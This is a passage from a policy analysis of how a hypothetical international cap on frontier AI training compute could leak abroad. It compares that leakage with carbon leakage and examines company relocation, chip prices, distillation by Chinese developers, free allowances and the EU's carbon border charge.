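Most of this capacity does not exist yet, and war has made the region riskier. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The first phase is going ahead, but The Straits Times reports that the UAE will probably spread the rest of the campus across the country. Spreading it out would protect it better from missiles but make it less useful for the largest training runs, because the chips in those runs constantly exchange results.

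### How much of the work could move

Even when chips exist in another country, other customers may be using them. Schmid and colleagues estimated how much AI computing could move between countries at short notice, measured by the electricity it uses:

S = E × min(1 − u, r × a + (1 − r) × b)

E is the electricity that AI uses in a year, and u is the share of AI chips already in use. Training accounts for a share r of the electricity, and inference for the rest. The fractions of training and inference that could run elsewhere are a and b. The formula takes the smaller of two limits, spare capacity and movable work.

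For 2024 the study put E at 43 terawatt-hours, u at 80%, r at 50%, a at 60% and b at 40%. Half of the work could then move, but only a fifth of the chips were free, so the answer is a fifth of 43, or 8.6 terawatt-hours. Training scores higher than inference because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer, though large datasets and privacy laws can tie it to a place. The 60% and 40% are judgements, since the researchers found no measurements. For 2028 they expect 304 terawatt-hours, of which about 61 could move. (They put the movable work in that year at 138 terawatt-hours, while their own assumptions give 120, but spare capacity is the tighter limit either way.)

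A shortage of spare chips abroad would limit leakage in the first months of a quota, but probably less than this formula implies. A frontier developer could outbid the customers who now rent those chips. If the quota covered only training on member territory, a developer with clusters on both sides of the border could also move training to its foreign cluster and inference to its domestic one, without buying more chips.

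### Whether a government could stop a company from leaving

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the US president could easily stop a company from moving abroad to escape American control completely. Such a company could not keep renting from American cloud providers, so it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

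Export regulations cover AI chips, and the president can change them without Congress. A company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them, even without a sale. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. It could cover payments and model weights as well as chips, and violators could go to prison. Courts recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs under that Act, but according to the post, that case is different because tariffs are taxes, not prohibitions. Moving in secret would not be feasible either, since smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees.

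According to the post, the company would probably also fail if it instead abandoned everything and started again abroad. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. Chip manufacturers need American equipment and software, so the government could press them to refuse the company's orders. It could also press banks, since nearly every major international bank wants access to the American market. If the company took its model weights illegally, a very capable model would appear abroad without a long training run to explain it, and investigators would probably notice.

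The post also argues that the government would want to use these powers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the United States has put heavy pressure on allies before, for example by using secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran sanctions. The post concludes that threats to relocate should carry little weight in negotiations over regulation. The argument is convincing about what would happen if OpenAI or Anthropic announced tomorrow that it was leaving, although no president has yet used these powers against a departing AI company.

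### Where that argument is weaker under a quota

Redwood Research argues that a company would lose its competitive position by abandoning its assets, but it is comparing the company with American rivals that keep growing. Under the imagined quota, those rivals could not grow freely, because no developer in a member country could use more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. A company that lost nearly everything but rented 100,000 H100s abroad could complete a run twice that size in about nine months. It would be much poorer than before but could still train the largest model of the year.

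The argument also depends on the president wanting to keep the company at home. A president who strongly disliked the quota would probably withdraw from the regime, and then developers would have no reason to leave. The harder case is a government that stays in, perhaps because it fears how other members would react, but does not want the quota to work. Such a government could use its power over exports to let a company's chips out of the country instead of stopping them. Members could reduce this risk by including a duty to refuse such exports in the agreement.

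The United States already helps its companies build abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the Abu Dhabi campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) reports that the agreement with the UAE provides for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. By comparison, OpenAI used a little over 100,000 chips to train Astra. Egan, who works at a Washington think tank, supports such partnerships but wants the United States to keep frontier training at home or with its closest allies and give other partners only smaller amounts of compute. A quota would make that distinction much more important but harder to maintain, because American developers would have a new reason to want frontier clusters abroad.

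A developer could also shift its computing abroad gradually, with no sudden departure for a president to block. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a developer's total capacity grew at that rate and it put every new cluster abroad, 60% of its capacity would be abroad after one year and 84% after two, without moving any existing chips. In practice, the shift would start slowly because new clusters take time to build.

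Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves as well, and cites a Biden administration rule that required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. The government has since rescinded that rule, and reinstating it would do little to protect a quota. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference in 2025, so a company with a similar split could comply by serving its users from American data centres and doing all of its training abroad.

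Developers in smaller member countries would be freer to leave. A French or Canadian developer may already rent its chips in another country, which would leave its home government with no chips to stop at the border. That government also cannot threaten banks and chip manufacturers around the world as the United States can. It would need American help, which it could expect if the United States was also a member. For now, the regime would lose little if these developers left, since the five top developers in Epoch AI's survey are all American. If the United States stayed outside, however, it would be the obvious place to go, and American export controls would not prevent the move.

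### Whether the host would stay outside

A government that attracts a frontier developer gains investment and influence, so it has some reason to refuse a quota. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments compete by using their AI rules to promote national interests, and that companies try to exploit this competition. Lancieri expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs with harmonised rules, but expects differences between countries to limit how much they harmonise.

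The countries that could host a large American cluster tend to depend on the United States. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to *The Straits Times*. A government that accepted those terms might well accept a quota too, or at least agree not to host runs that exceed it. Malaysia is less predictable. According to Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, it works with both American and Chinese interests and wants to stay non-aligned, but it has introduced a licensing system for advanced American chips and agreed to help investigate smuggling.

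China is more independent and has more compute than either, but an American developer would be very unlikely to move there, and the United States would be very unlikely to allow it. So if the United States joined the regime and enforced it, an American developer would struggle to find a host country that had enough chips, welcomed the company and could resist American pressure. If the United States joined but tolerated evasion, the Gulf would be a plausible destination.

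### Moving a run instead of a company

A developer can train abroad without moving, for example by renting a cluster in Abu Dhabi while its engineers stay in California. The engineers can send the code and data over the internet, start the run remotely and download the finished weights. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about export controls, the compute researcher Lennart Heim points out that AI chips differ from missiles because "you can dial in remotely". Chinese customers already use cloud computing outside China, and Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit this.

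This route avoids most of the obstacles that Redwood Research describes. The company keeps its staff, banks and investors, and sends no existing chips abroad. According to the post, the government tolerates chip exports partly because the profits stay in the United States. The profits would also stay if an American company trained on American-owned chips in the Gulf, so a president who would stop OpenAI from leaving might be willing to let it train there.

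Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI also reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting makes it harder for a developer to leave, because most of its chips belong to a company subject to American law. But renting would make it easier to move a single training run if the chips' owner also had a large data centre abroad.

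Members can deal with developers moving abroad by choosing between a territorial quota, which counts training in member countries by any developer, and a quota on developers, which counts all of a licensee's training, including training abroad.

| Training run | Territorial quota | Quota on developers |
|---|---|---|
| A licensee trains at home | Counts | Counts |
| A licensee trains on a cluster in a non-member country | Does not count | Counts |
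| A non-member's developer rents a cluster in a member country | Counts | Does not count |
| A former licensee has moved to a non-member country and trains there | Does not count | Does not count |

Europe's carbon market is territorial, so a steelmaker can escape it by producing more at a plant it owns elsewhere. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for this shift and did not find it. A quota on developers would count their training abroad as well. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, it would use as much of its quota as it would in Texas, so it would gain nothing by going there. Members would probably also want a territorial quota, because a quota on developers alone would let a foreign company train without limit in a data centre in Ohio.

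A quota on developers would be harder to enforce, because inspectors could not enter a foreign data centre without the host country's permission. Regulators could require licensees to rent only from cloud providers that hand over usage records, and most of the large providers are American. The government could still act against a licensee that concealed a foreign training run, because the company would have offices, customers and bank accounts at home.

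The law would also have to define carefully who counts as the developer. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that Gulf funds are discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. A minority stake would not change who controls the company, but a joint venture 51% owned by a Gulf partner might fall outside a quota that covered only majority-owned subsidiaries. A licensee could also train a model up to its limit and then license the weights to an independent company abroad, which would continue the training on its own chips. To prevent both, the quota would have to cover joint ventures in which a licensee has a substantial role and restrict the transfer of weights for further training.

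## How training can grow abroad when no developer moves

Even if every licensee kept all its training at home, a quota could still change how much developers outside the regime train. It could make chips cheaper for them, bring them customers and investors, help them hire researchers, or lead their governments to relax safety rules. It could also slow them down, because they learn a great deal from the companies the quota would restrain. These effects are all inferred, since no quota exists, but plenty of recent evidence shows how closely Chinese developers follow American ones.

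### Cheaper chips

When countries with a carbon price burn less coal, oil and gas, the world price of these fuels falls and other countries burn more of them. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, calls this the fossil fuel price channel. In economic models it usually causes more leakage than factories closing or moving, though politicians worry more about the factories. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, simulated EU climate policy and found that cheaper fuel causes more leakage than lost competitiveness does, unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand responds weakly.

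The same could happen with AI chips. If members' developers needed fewer chips, sellers would lower their prices to find other buyers, and developers in the fifth country would buy more. How many more depends on three numbers:

- s, the share of the world's AI chips that non-members buy
- η, the elasticity of their demand, which is the percentage by which their purchases rise when the price falls by 1%
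- ε, the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which production falls when the price falls by 1%

Suppose the price falls by a small fraction p, and count chips as a share of world production. Non-members then buy ηsp more chips, and manufacturers make εp fewer. Members' purchases must have fallen by the sum of the two, because manufacturers either sell a chip that members give up to a non-member or do not make it. The leakage rate is the increase outside divided by the fall inside, and p cancels out:

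L = ηsp / (εp + ηsp) = ηs / (ε + ηs)

If non-members buy 20% of all chips and η and ε are both 1, the leakage rate is 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%. If ε is only 0.2, the rate is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. If production did not respond to the price at all (ε = 0), non-members would end up with every chip that members gave up, and the rate would be 100%. *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures* (Boeters and Bollen, 2012) makes the same point about fuel in fixed supply.

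*Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2007) derives an equivalent formula for fuel and compares it with 17 results from published climate models. As the formula predicts, leakage was generally lower in models where fuel supply was more elastic. A model with a supply elasticity of 8 gave leakage rates of 2% and 5%, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 gave 21%.

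Nobody seems to have published such elasticities for AI chips, but supply is probably inelastic at first. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all AI chips, in only a couple of plants. A chip plant takes years to build and costs a lot even when idle, so in the first year or two the industry would probably cut prices more than production. Later it could cancel new plants. Non-members' demand would also respond slowly, because they need data centres with enough power to run the chips. This matters because the leakage rate depends on the ratio of the two elasticities, so it would be 17% whether both were 0.2 or both were 1.

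The formula covers only the chips that members stop buying, and a cap on training alone may reduce their purchases very little. Unlike a power station with unburned coal, a developer that trains less has other uses for its chips. It can serve more users or let its models reason for longer before they answer. If the quota covers only final training runs, the developer can also use the chips for experiments.

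Suppose the four licensed companies would have bought a million chips, half of them for training that the quota covers. The cap removes 40% of that training, which frees 200,000 chips. If the companies find other uses for 150,000 of these, they buy 50,000 fewer. At a leakage rate of 17%, non-members buy about 8,300 more chips, and at 50% they buy 25,000 more. If non-members use half of the extra chips for training, the leakage rate for training is 2% in the first case and 6% in the second.

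These rates are low, but in the second year of the imagined regime, a rate of 1.1% would be enough for a training run outside the regime to exceed the largest run that members allow. However, a general fall in prices would spread the extra chips among many buyers, so it is less likely than a new foreign cluster to lead to one very large run.

The companies might also buy fewer chips for inference. Much of their spending depends on how much more revenue they expect from bigger models, and a cap would lower that expectation. A quota on all compute would free many more chips, since the companies could not switch them to inference.

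Governments have done little about the fuel price channel. Pirlot gives three reasons: the effect partly corrects itself because extra demand abroad pushes the price back up, the causes of world fuel prices are complex, and cheaper fuel abroad does not directly harm companies at home. Boeters and Bollen add that border measures cannot systematically influence this channel. A charge on imported AI services would probably have the same weakness, but banning chip exports to non-members would stop those countries from buying the chips that members gave up.

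### Customers and investors

A carbon price helps foreign producers because their domestic competitors have to pay it. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2018), distinguishes production leakage, in which foreign producers gain market share, from investment leakage, in which production capacity shifts abroad. A compute quota could cause both, but probably more slowly than a carbon price does.

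A carbon price adds to the cost of every tonne of steel, but training is a one-off cost, and serving another user takes up none of a company's quota. Licensees would therefore have no need to raise their prices when the cap began. They would lose customers later, once outside developers had better models, or equally good ones at a lower price.

Many customers already seem willing to switch. OpenRouter is a platform that lets software developers send requests to models from many companies. Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, drew about 66% of its activity in July 2026, and American developers drew 33%, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on industrial policy and the AI supply chain. OpenRouter users can change models very easily, so these figures overstate how quickly a bank or a hospital would switch.

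Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes a co-founder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI. He estimates that Chinese models can handle "reasonably well" about 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. American models are still better at the hardest tasks, but a quota might gradually remove that advantage. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, finds that a small lead in performance can bring a large lead in adoption, because users tend to choose the best model available.

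More customers do not necessarily mean more training, however. A foreign steelworks that wins an order burns more coal to fill it, but an AI developer that wins a customer needs more chips for inference, and if it is short of chips, it may have to take them from training. The added revenue could pay for a larger training run later, but the developer may earn very little from open-weight models because other companies can host them without paying it.

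Investors might react sooner than customers because they have to guess which company will have the best models in a few years. If they expected the quota to last, they could fund developers outside the regime while the licensees were still ahead. Chen and colleagues found the clearest sign of carbon leakage in investment, too. But money would not be enough in a country that could not buy chips or power them.

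Lost business could also weaken the quota through lobbying. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that companies undercut by less cautious foreign competitors would lobby their governments against joining an agreement. Companies outside the agreement would also lobby against it, because they would profit from staying free to train.

### Researchers who change country

The movement of researchers has no close counterpart in carbon leakage, because a steel engineer who emigrates does not move any emissions abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could make a disproportionate difference to a foreign project. This is plausible but unmeasured, since nobody can have counted the researchers who left because of a compute quota.

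The group is also writing about a complete halt to work on superintelligence, which would end many researchers' current jobs. A quota would leave most of them with plenty to do, especially if it covered only final runs and not experiments. The people who most want to build the largest models would have the strongest reason to leave.

How many researchers move also depends on which countries stay outside the regime. If the United States stayed out, a Canadian or French researcher could find a job there fairly easily. If China were the main non-member, few American researchers would probably move, but some Chinese researchers in the United States might go home.

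Researchers who move abroad bring no chips, so the total amount of training there might not change, but developers there could get more out of it. Suppose members' developers have better methods, and can get as much from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as an outside developer gets from 6 × 10²⁶. An outside run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then exceed the 5 × 10²⁶ that members allow, but would produce a weaker model than the members' best. If a few researchers brought the better methods with them, the same run would produce a stronger model than any member could train, but the leakage rate would stay the same.

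The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes making it illegal for people from member countries to fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest, and those who stayed could get paid positions in safer fields. Such laws would be harder to justify under a quota than under a halt, because an engineer could be arrested for doing abroad what former colleagues do legally at home on a smaller scale. Paying people to stay is easier to defend, although a government might struggle to match the salaries offered abroad.

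### Governments that relax their own rules

Models of carbon leakage usually treat other countries' policies as fixed. Gerlagh and Kuik do too, though they note that leakage gives governments an extra reason to let others bear the cost of cutting emissions. A compute quota could influence other governments' policies much more than a carbon policy would, because many of them see AI as a race.

A government outside the regime would have a better chance of leading in AI if the current leaders slowed down. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that if the leading country halted alone, the country in second place would catch up and keep going. A state that thought it could reach superintelligence before others could stop it might "dash for the finish line". Even a less ambitious government might drop safety tests, approve data centres faster or subsidise them.

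But restraint by the leaders could also discourage other governments from loosening their rules. If a rival had capped its own training, the race against it would be a less convincing excuse for the deregulation that Abiri criticises. A government might also keep its rules in place because it wanted the quota to survive. If it relaxed them and members responded by lifting their own limits, as Aguirre suggests the United States might, it could soon face competitors with no limits.

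It is hard to say which reaction would be more common, and it probably depends on how far behind a country is. A government whose developers are four months behind has much more to gain from a dash than one whose developers are three years behind.

Even if a non-member government relaxed its rules, training there might not increase, because it has no quota to loosen and the main limits are likely to be chips, money and electricity. Subsidies and faster building permits would ease those limits, so they could cause leakage. Dropping safety tests might make each model more dangerous while adding hardly any FLOP.

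### How a quota could reduce training abroad

*Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) showed that a carbon tax can reduce emissions elsewhere, because the taxed industry may switch to cleaner inputs and draw resources away from other industries, which then shrink. A compute quota could have a similar effect. Licensees that could not train larger models might spend the money on inference chips and engineers instead, leaving fewer of both for developers outside the regime.

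The other way is through new technology. If a carbon price leads companies to invent energy-saving machines, companies in other countries may adopt them. Gerlagh and Kuik added this effect to a CGE model in which the leakage rate was otherwise 14%, or 17% if the United States and Australia did not take part. Leakage became negative once 20–30% of the model's energy savings came from new technology that spread freely across borders. In *Spill or leak?* (2014), a later version of the study, they also concluded that such spillovers can offset leakage. In their simpler formula, spillovers cannot do so when fuel supply is very inelastic, because the effect of cheaper fuel is then too strong.

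A more efficient furnace reduces emissions in any country that uses it, but a more efficient training method lets a foreign developer build a more capable model with the chips it has. A quota might push licensees to find such methods, as chip shortages have pushed Chinese developers to do. If the licensees published them, developers outside the regime could also use them to build more capable models.

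Negative leakage in AI is more likely to come from licensees slowing down. Outside developers learn from frontier companies' papers, open-weight models and model outputs, and would have less to learn from if those companies produced less.

### How far Chinese developers depend on American ones

Open-weight models let developers benefit from compute they could not buy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that China cannot easily acquire the newest training chips, but that its developers can build on models that American companies trained with those chips, such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. This help has probably become less important. According to *The ATOM Report*, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024 and were still ahead in January 2026.

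Model outputs are a more important source. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Toner (2026), a researcher on US–China AI competition and an OpenAI board member until 2023, told a US Senate committee that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. In a joint advisory in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe distillation as the core of the development strategy of six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and say that it makes development much faster and cheaper.

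Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own science for its progress. An industry analyst in the same article attributes much of that progress to more efficient algorithms. The US agencies and the Chinese ministry both have political reasons for their accounts, but both accounts could be partly true, since a company can copy a competitor's answers and still design a better algorithm.

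Chinese developers are not far behind American ones. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models from any country were four months behind the best closed ones on average. Mozilla reported the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

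Test scores also suggest that China is narrowing the AI gap with the US. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. The Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret, because a 3% difference in scores could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

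How close a Chinese model seems to the US frontier depends on which US model it is compared with. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi-K3 in July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) found that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, but the independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi-K3 third, behind those two models.

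A developer four months behind the leaders could be copying them quickly, or it could be nearly as good on its own, so a short lag does not prove that it depends on them. Under a quota, a developer that relies on copying would slow down with the leaders, while one that is nearly as good on its own would soon pass them.

### When outside developers would slow down and when they would overtake

A simple model shows this difference. Let the pace of frontier progress without a quota be 1. Outside developers progress at a pace of a + b × lag, where lag is the number of years they are behind the frontier, a is the pace they could manage with nobody ahead of them, and b is how much each year of lag adds to their pace by letting them learn from those ahead. Suppose that without a quota they stay seven months behind. Their pace is then also 1, so b = (1 − a) / (7/12).

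Now suppose that a strict quota reduces members' pace to 0.25. The result depends on a:

| Outside developers' own pace (a) | What happens to their lag | Their pace in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | It shrinks to about two weeks, but they never take the lead | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | They take the lead after about 15 months | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | They take the lead after about 10 months | 0.9 |

In all three cases, outside developers end up progressing more slowly than they would have without the quota, so it reduces capability abroad even when they overtake developers inside it. In the middle case, when they take the lead, they are about four and a half months behind where they would have been without the quota. That outcome is a success for someone who wants to slow AI down everywhere, but a failure for someone who wants the most capable model to stay where regulators can inspect it.

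The amount of compute could change in the opposite direction. If distillation makes development cheaper, as the US agencies say, a developer with less to copy might use more FLOP to make the same progress. Leakage measured in FLOP would then be positive even though the models improved more slowly. But slower progress at the frontier could reduce training abroad, for example if investors saw less need to spend heavily on catching up.

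In this model, outside developers overtake members only if their own pace, a, is faster than the members' pace under the quota. If a is 0.5, a quota that slowed members to 0.6 would slow everyone else to 0.6 in the long run, and members would keep a small lead. A quota that slowed members to below 0.5 would slow the world a little more, but members would lose their lead. Cheaper chips, new investors, experienced researchers and government subsidies would raise a, so a quota that was safe at first might become too strict a few years later.

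Members could also make copying harder. In the middle case, if they stopped it completely when the quota began, outside developers would need 28 months to take the lead instead of 15. Stopping it completely would be difficult because licensees would still want to sell access to their models and publish some of their research.

Nobody knows the value of a for China, but recent efforts to stop distillation may help in estimating it. If all copying stopped and American companies kept their current pace, the Chinese lag would grow by six months a year if a is 0.5, but by only about one month a year if a is 0.9. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and named a crackdown on distillation as one of the causes. A rapid increase in the lag would suggest that Chinese developers depend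 heavily on American models, but it would be hard to interpret because export controls and the limits of Chinese chips could also widen the lag.

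## Free allowances and border charges, applied to compute

Governments that price carbon limit leakage mainly by giving firms free allowances or by charging importers for the emissions of foreign producers. The EU is gradually replacing free allowances with a border charge. Both remedies narrow the cost gap between domestic and foreign producers. A compute quota would also raise costs, but its main effect on developers would be to stop them from training the models they want, and neither remedy does much about that.

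### How free allocation keeps firms at home

The simplest form of free allocation is grandfathering, which gives each firm a fixed fraction of its past emissions. Benchmarking is more common. Bornstein and Bedi give its formula as:

A = O × B × C

A is the number of allowances a firm receives, and O is its output, such as tonnes of steel. B is the benchmark, the emissions per tonne of an efficient producer. C is an assistance factor, often 1, which a government can raise for firms that might otherwise leave.

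Suppose the benchmark is 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and a plant that makes a million tonnes of steel emits 1.5 million tonnes. With an assistance factor of 1, it receives 1.3 million allowances and has to buy 200,000. At €80 each, those cost €16 million, while buying all its allowances would cost €120 million. Its owner still has a reason to cut emissions, because each tonne avoided saves €80. The owner also has a reason to keep production in Europe, because the plant receives fewer allowances if it makes less steel. Under grandfathering, the owner would lack this second incentive, since it could move production abroad and sell the allowances it received for past emissions.

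This protection has been nearly complete for European steel. According to Sandbag's *EU Steelmaking* (2026), a brief from a climate think tank, a typical blast-furnace plant emits 1.299 tonnes of CO₂ for each tonne of hot-rolled coil, a basic sheet steel. Without the cuts that began this year, it would receive 1.265 free allowances per tonne of coil. Covering the shortfall would cost €2.72 per tonne of coil, which sells for about €600. Some plants profit from the system. Sandbag calculates that a plant using direct reduction, a cleaner way to make iron, receives 0.858 more allowances per tonne than it needs.

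### Free allowances for AI inference

Bornstein and Bedi argue that AI companies would likewise relocate to avoid paying for FLOP allowances. They call this "AI leakage" and propose to prevent it by giving the allowances away. They infer the risk from carbon markets and offer no other evidence that companies would move.

Their scheme would cap inference but not frontier training, because they fear that a cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete, so they measure allowances in units of power. In their version of the formula, O is the number of FLOP a company uses for inference and B, the benchmark, is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark could run 25% more FLOP than before, or run the same number and sell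 a fifth of its allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi also model how a company would respond. If it uses x FLOP, its models' error is x⁻ᵏ, where k is a positive constant, and each FLOP costs a. The company minimises the sum of error and cost, x⁻ᵏ + ax, by choosing:

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If allowances trade at a price b per FLOP, each FLOP effectively costs a + b, and the best choice becomes:

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

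The number of free allowances does not appear in the second formula, so it affects the company's finances but not how much compute the company uses. For example, if k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company cuts its compute from 10 units to 7.07. If it received 10 units free, it would sell 2.93 of them and be better off than with no scheme, so it would have no reason to leave. If it received only 5, it would have to buy 2.07 and would be worse off than with no scheme.

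But companies cannot all be sellers. If they are all alike and the cap holds each to 7.07 units, each receives exactly what it uses and has nothing to sell. The sum of error and cost is then 6% higher than with no scheme. Nobody has paid for an allowance, so the whole loss comes from using less compute. Bornstein and Bedi avoid this result because they assume a price for allowances instead of deriving it from the cap. If a regulator gave every company 10 units, the price would fall to zero and no company would cut its compute use.

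### Why free allowances do not help with a forbidden run

In the imagined regime, four licensees together want to use 10 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training, and the cap allows them 6 × 10²⁷. At the invented price of $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, buying the whole cap at auction would cost them $6 billion a year. Free allocation in equal shares would save each of them $1.5 billion. A company that wanted 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then have to buy rights to only 0.5 × 10²⁷, which would reduce its annual savings from leaving from $2 billion to $500 million. If cost was its main reason for leaving, free allocation might be enough to make it stay.

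The other 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of planned training still could not take place inside the regime. A steelmaker under a carbon cap can install a cleaner furnace and make as much steel as before, because emissions are only a by-product of steelmaking. Compute, however, is one of the main things that make a model capable. A licensee could partly make up for the loss with better algorithms, but a competitor abroad could use similar algorithms with more compute.

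A limit on single runs makes free allowances even less useful. If no run may exceed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a licensee cannot train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, however many allowances it holds.

The regulator could raise the assistance factor for the company most likely to leave, but only by giving the others less. Suppose each licensee wants 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the regulator gives one of them the full amount. The other three then share 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than half of what they want. They would have more reason to leave, and every licensee would have learned that threatening to leave gets a company a larger allowance.

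It is also hard to choose a measure of output for a training benchmark. If it were FLOP, as in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, developers would earn more allowances by training more. If it were scores on capability tests, the regulator would reward the progress that a safety regime is meant to slow. Revenue might be the least bad choice, since a developer can raise it without training a larger model, but it would favour the companies that are already biggest.

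### How the EU's border charge works

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Its founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), states its purpose as preventing carbon leakage, and thereby reducing global emissions. An importer goes through these steps:

1. It obtains authorisation to import the covered goods. Importers of small quantities are exempt.
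2. It declares the goods' embedded emissions, which are the emissions from making them. It can use verified data from the foreign plant or a default value for the country, which includes a mark-up of 10% this year, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.
3. It subtracts an adjustment for the free allowances that European producers still receive. This is 97.5% of a benchmark in 2026, 95% in 2027 and 90% in 2028, and will reach zero in 2034.
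4. It deducts any carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad.
5. It buys and hands in a certificate for each remaining tonne.

The price of a CBAM certificate follows the average auction price of EU allowances. It was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*) and €82.32 for the third, the latest so far (Crane, 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*).

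Sandbag worked through the charge on Chinese hot-rolled coil at the first-quarter price. The benchmarks come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025). At the third-quarter price, and assuming that the Chinese producer paid no carbon price at home, the calculation is:

| One tonne of Chinese hot-rolled coil, 2026 | Verified plant data | Default values |
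|---|---|---|
| Declared emissions (tonnes of CO₂) | 1.84 | 3.49 |
| Adjustment for free allocation | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Certificates needed | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| Cost at €82.32 | €58 | €177 |

The 1.84 tonnes is an estimated average for Chinese producers, and a particular mill could be well above or below it. The charge is roughly 10% of the product's price of about €600 with verified data and 30% without, which gives the exporter a strong reason to let a verifier in. A typical European blast-furnace plant would pay about €5 by the same method, mostly because it emits less per tonne and still receives most of its allowances free. Once free allocation ends, the importer would pay a charge of €151 on the Chinese coil with verified data, at the same certificate price.

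The EU settled the rules for step 4 only this November. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that importers can deduct payments under carbon taxes and mandatory carbon markets, including those of China, India, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The foreign scheme must be binding and apply to exported goods. Importers can deduct only the net payment, after subtracting any free allowances or refunds the exporter received, and an independent certifier must confirm the actual amount. If a steelmaker has paid €8 in carbon costs on a tonne of steel and certificates average €80, the importer needs 0.1 fewer certificates for that tonne.

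### The first year, and the revision of December 2026

The charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but no importer has paid it yet. Certificates for this year's imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The first declarations are due by 30 September 2027, and importers face a penalty of €100 for each tonne they fail to cover (Mondaq, *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*). So it is too early to measure whether CBAM reduces leakage.

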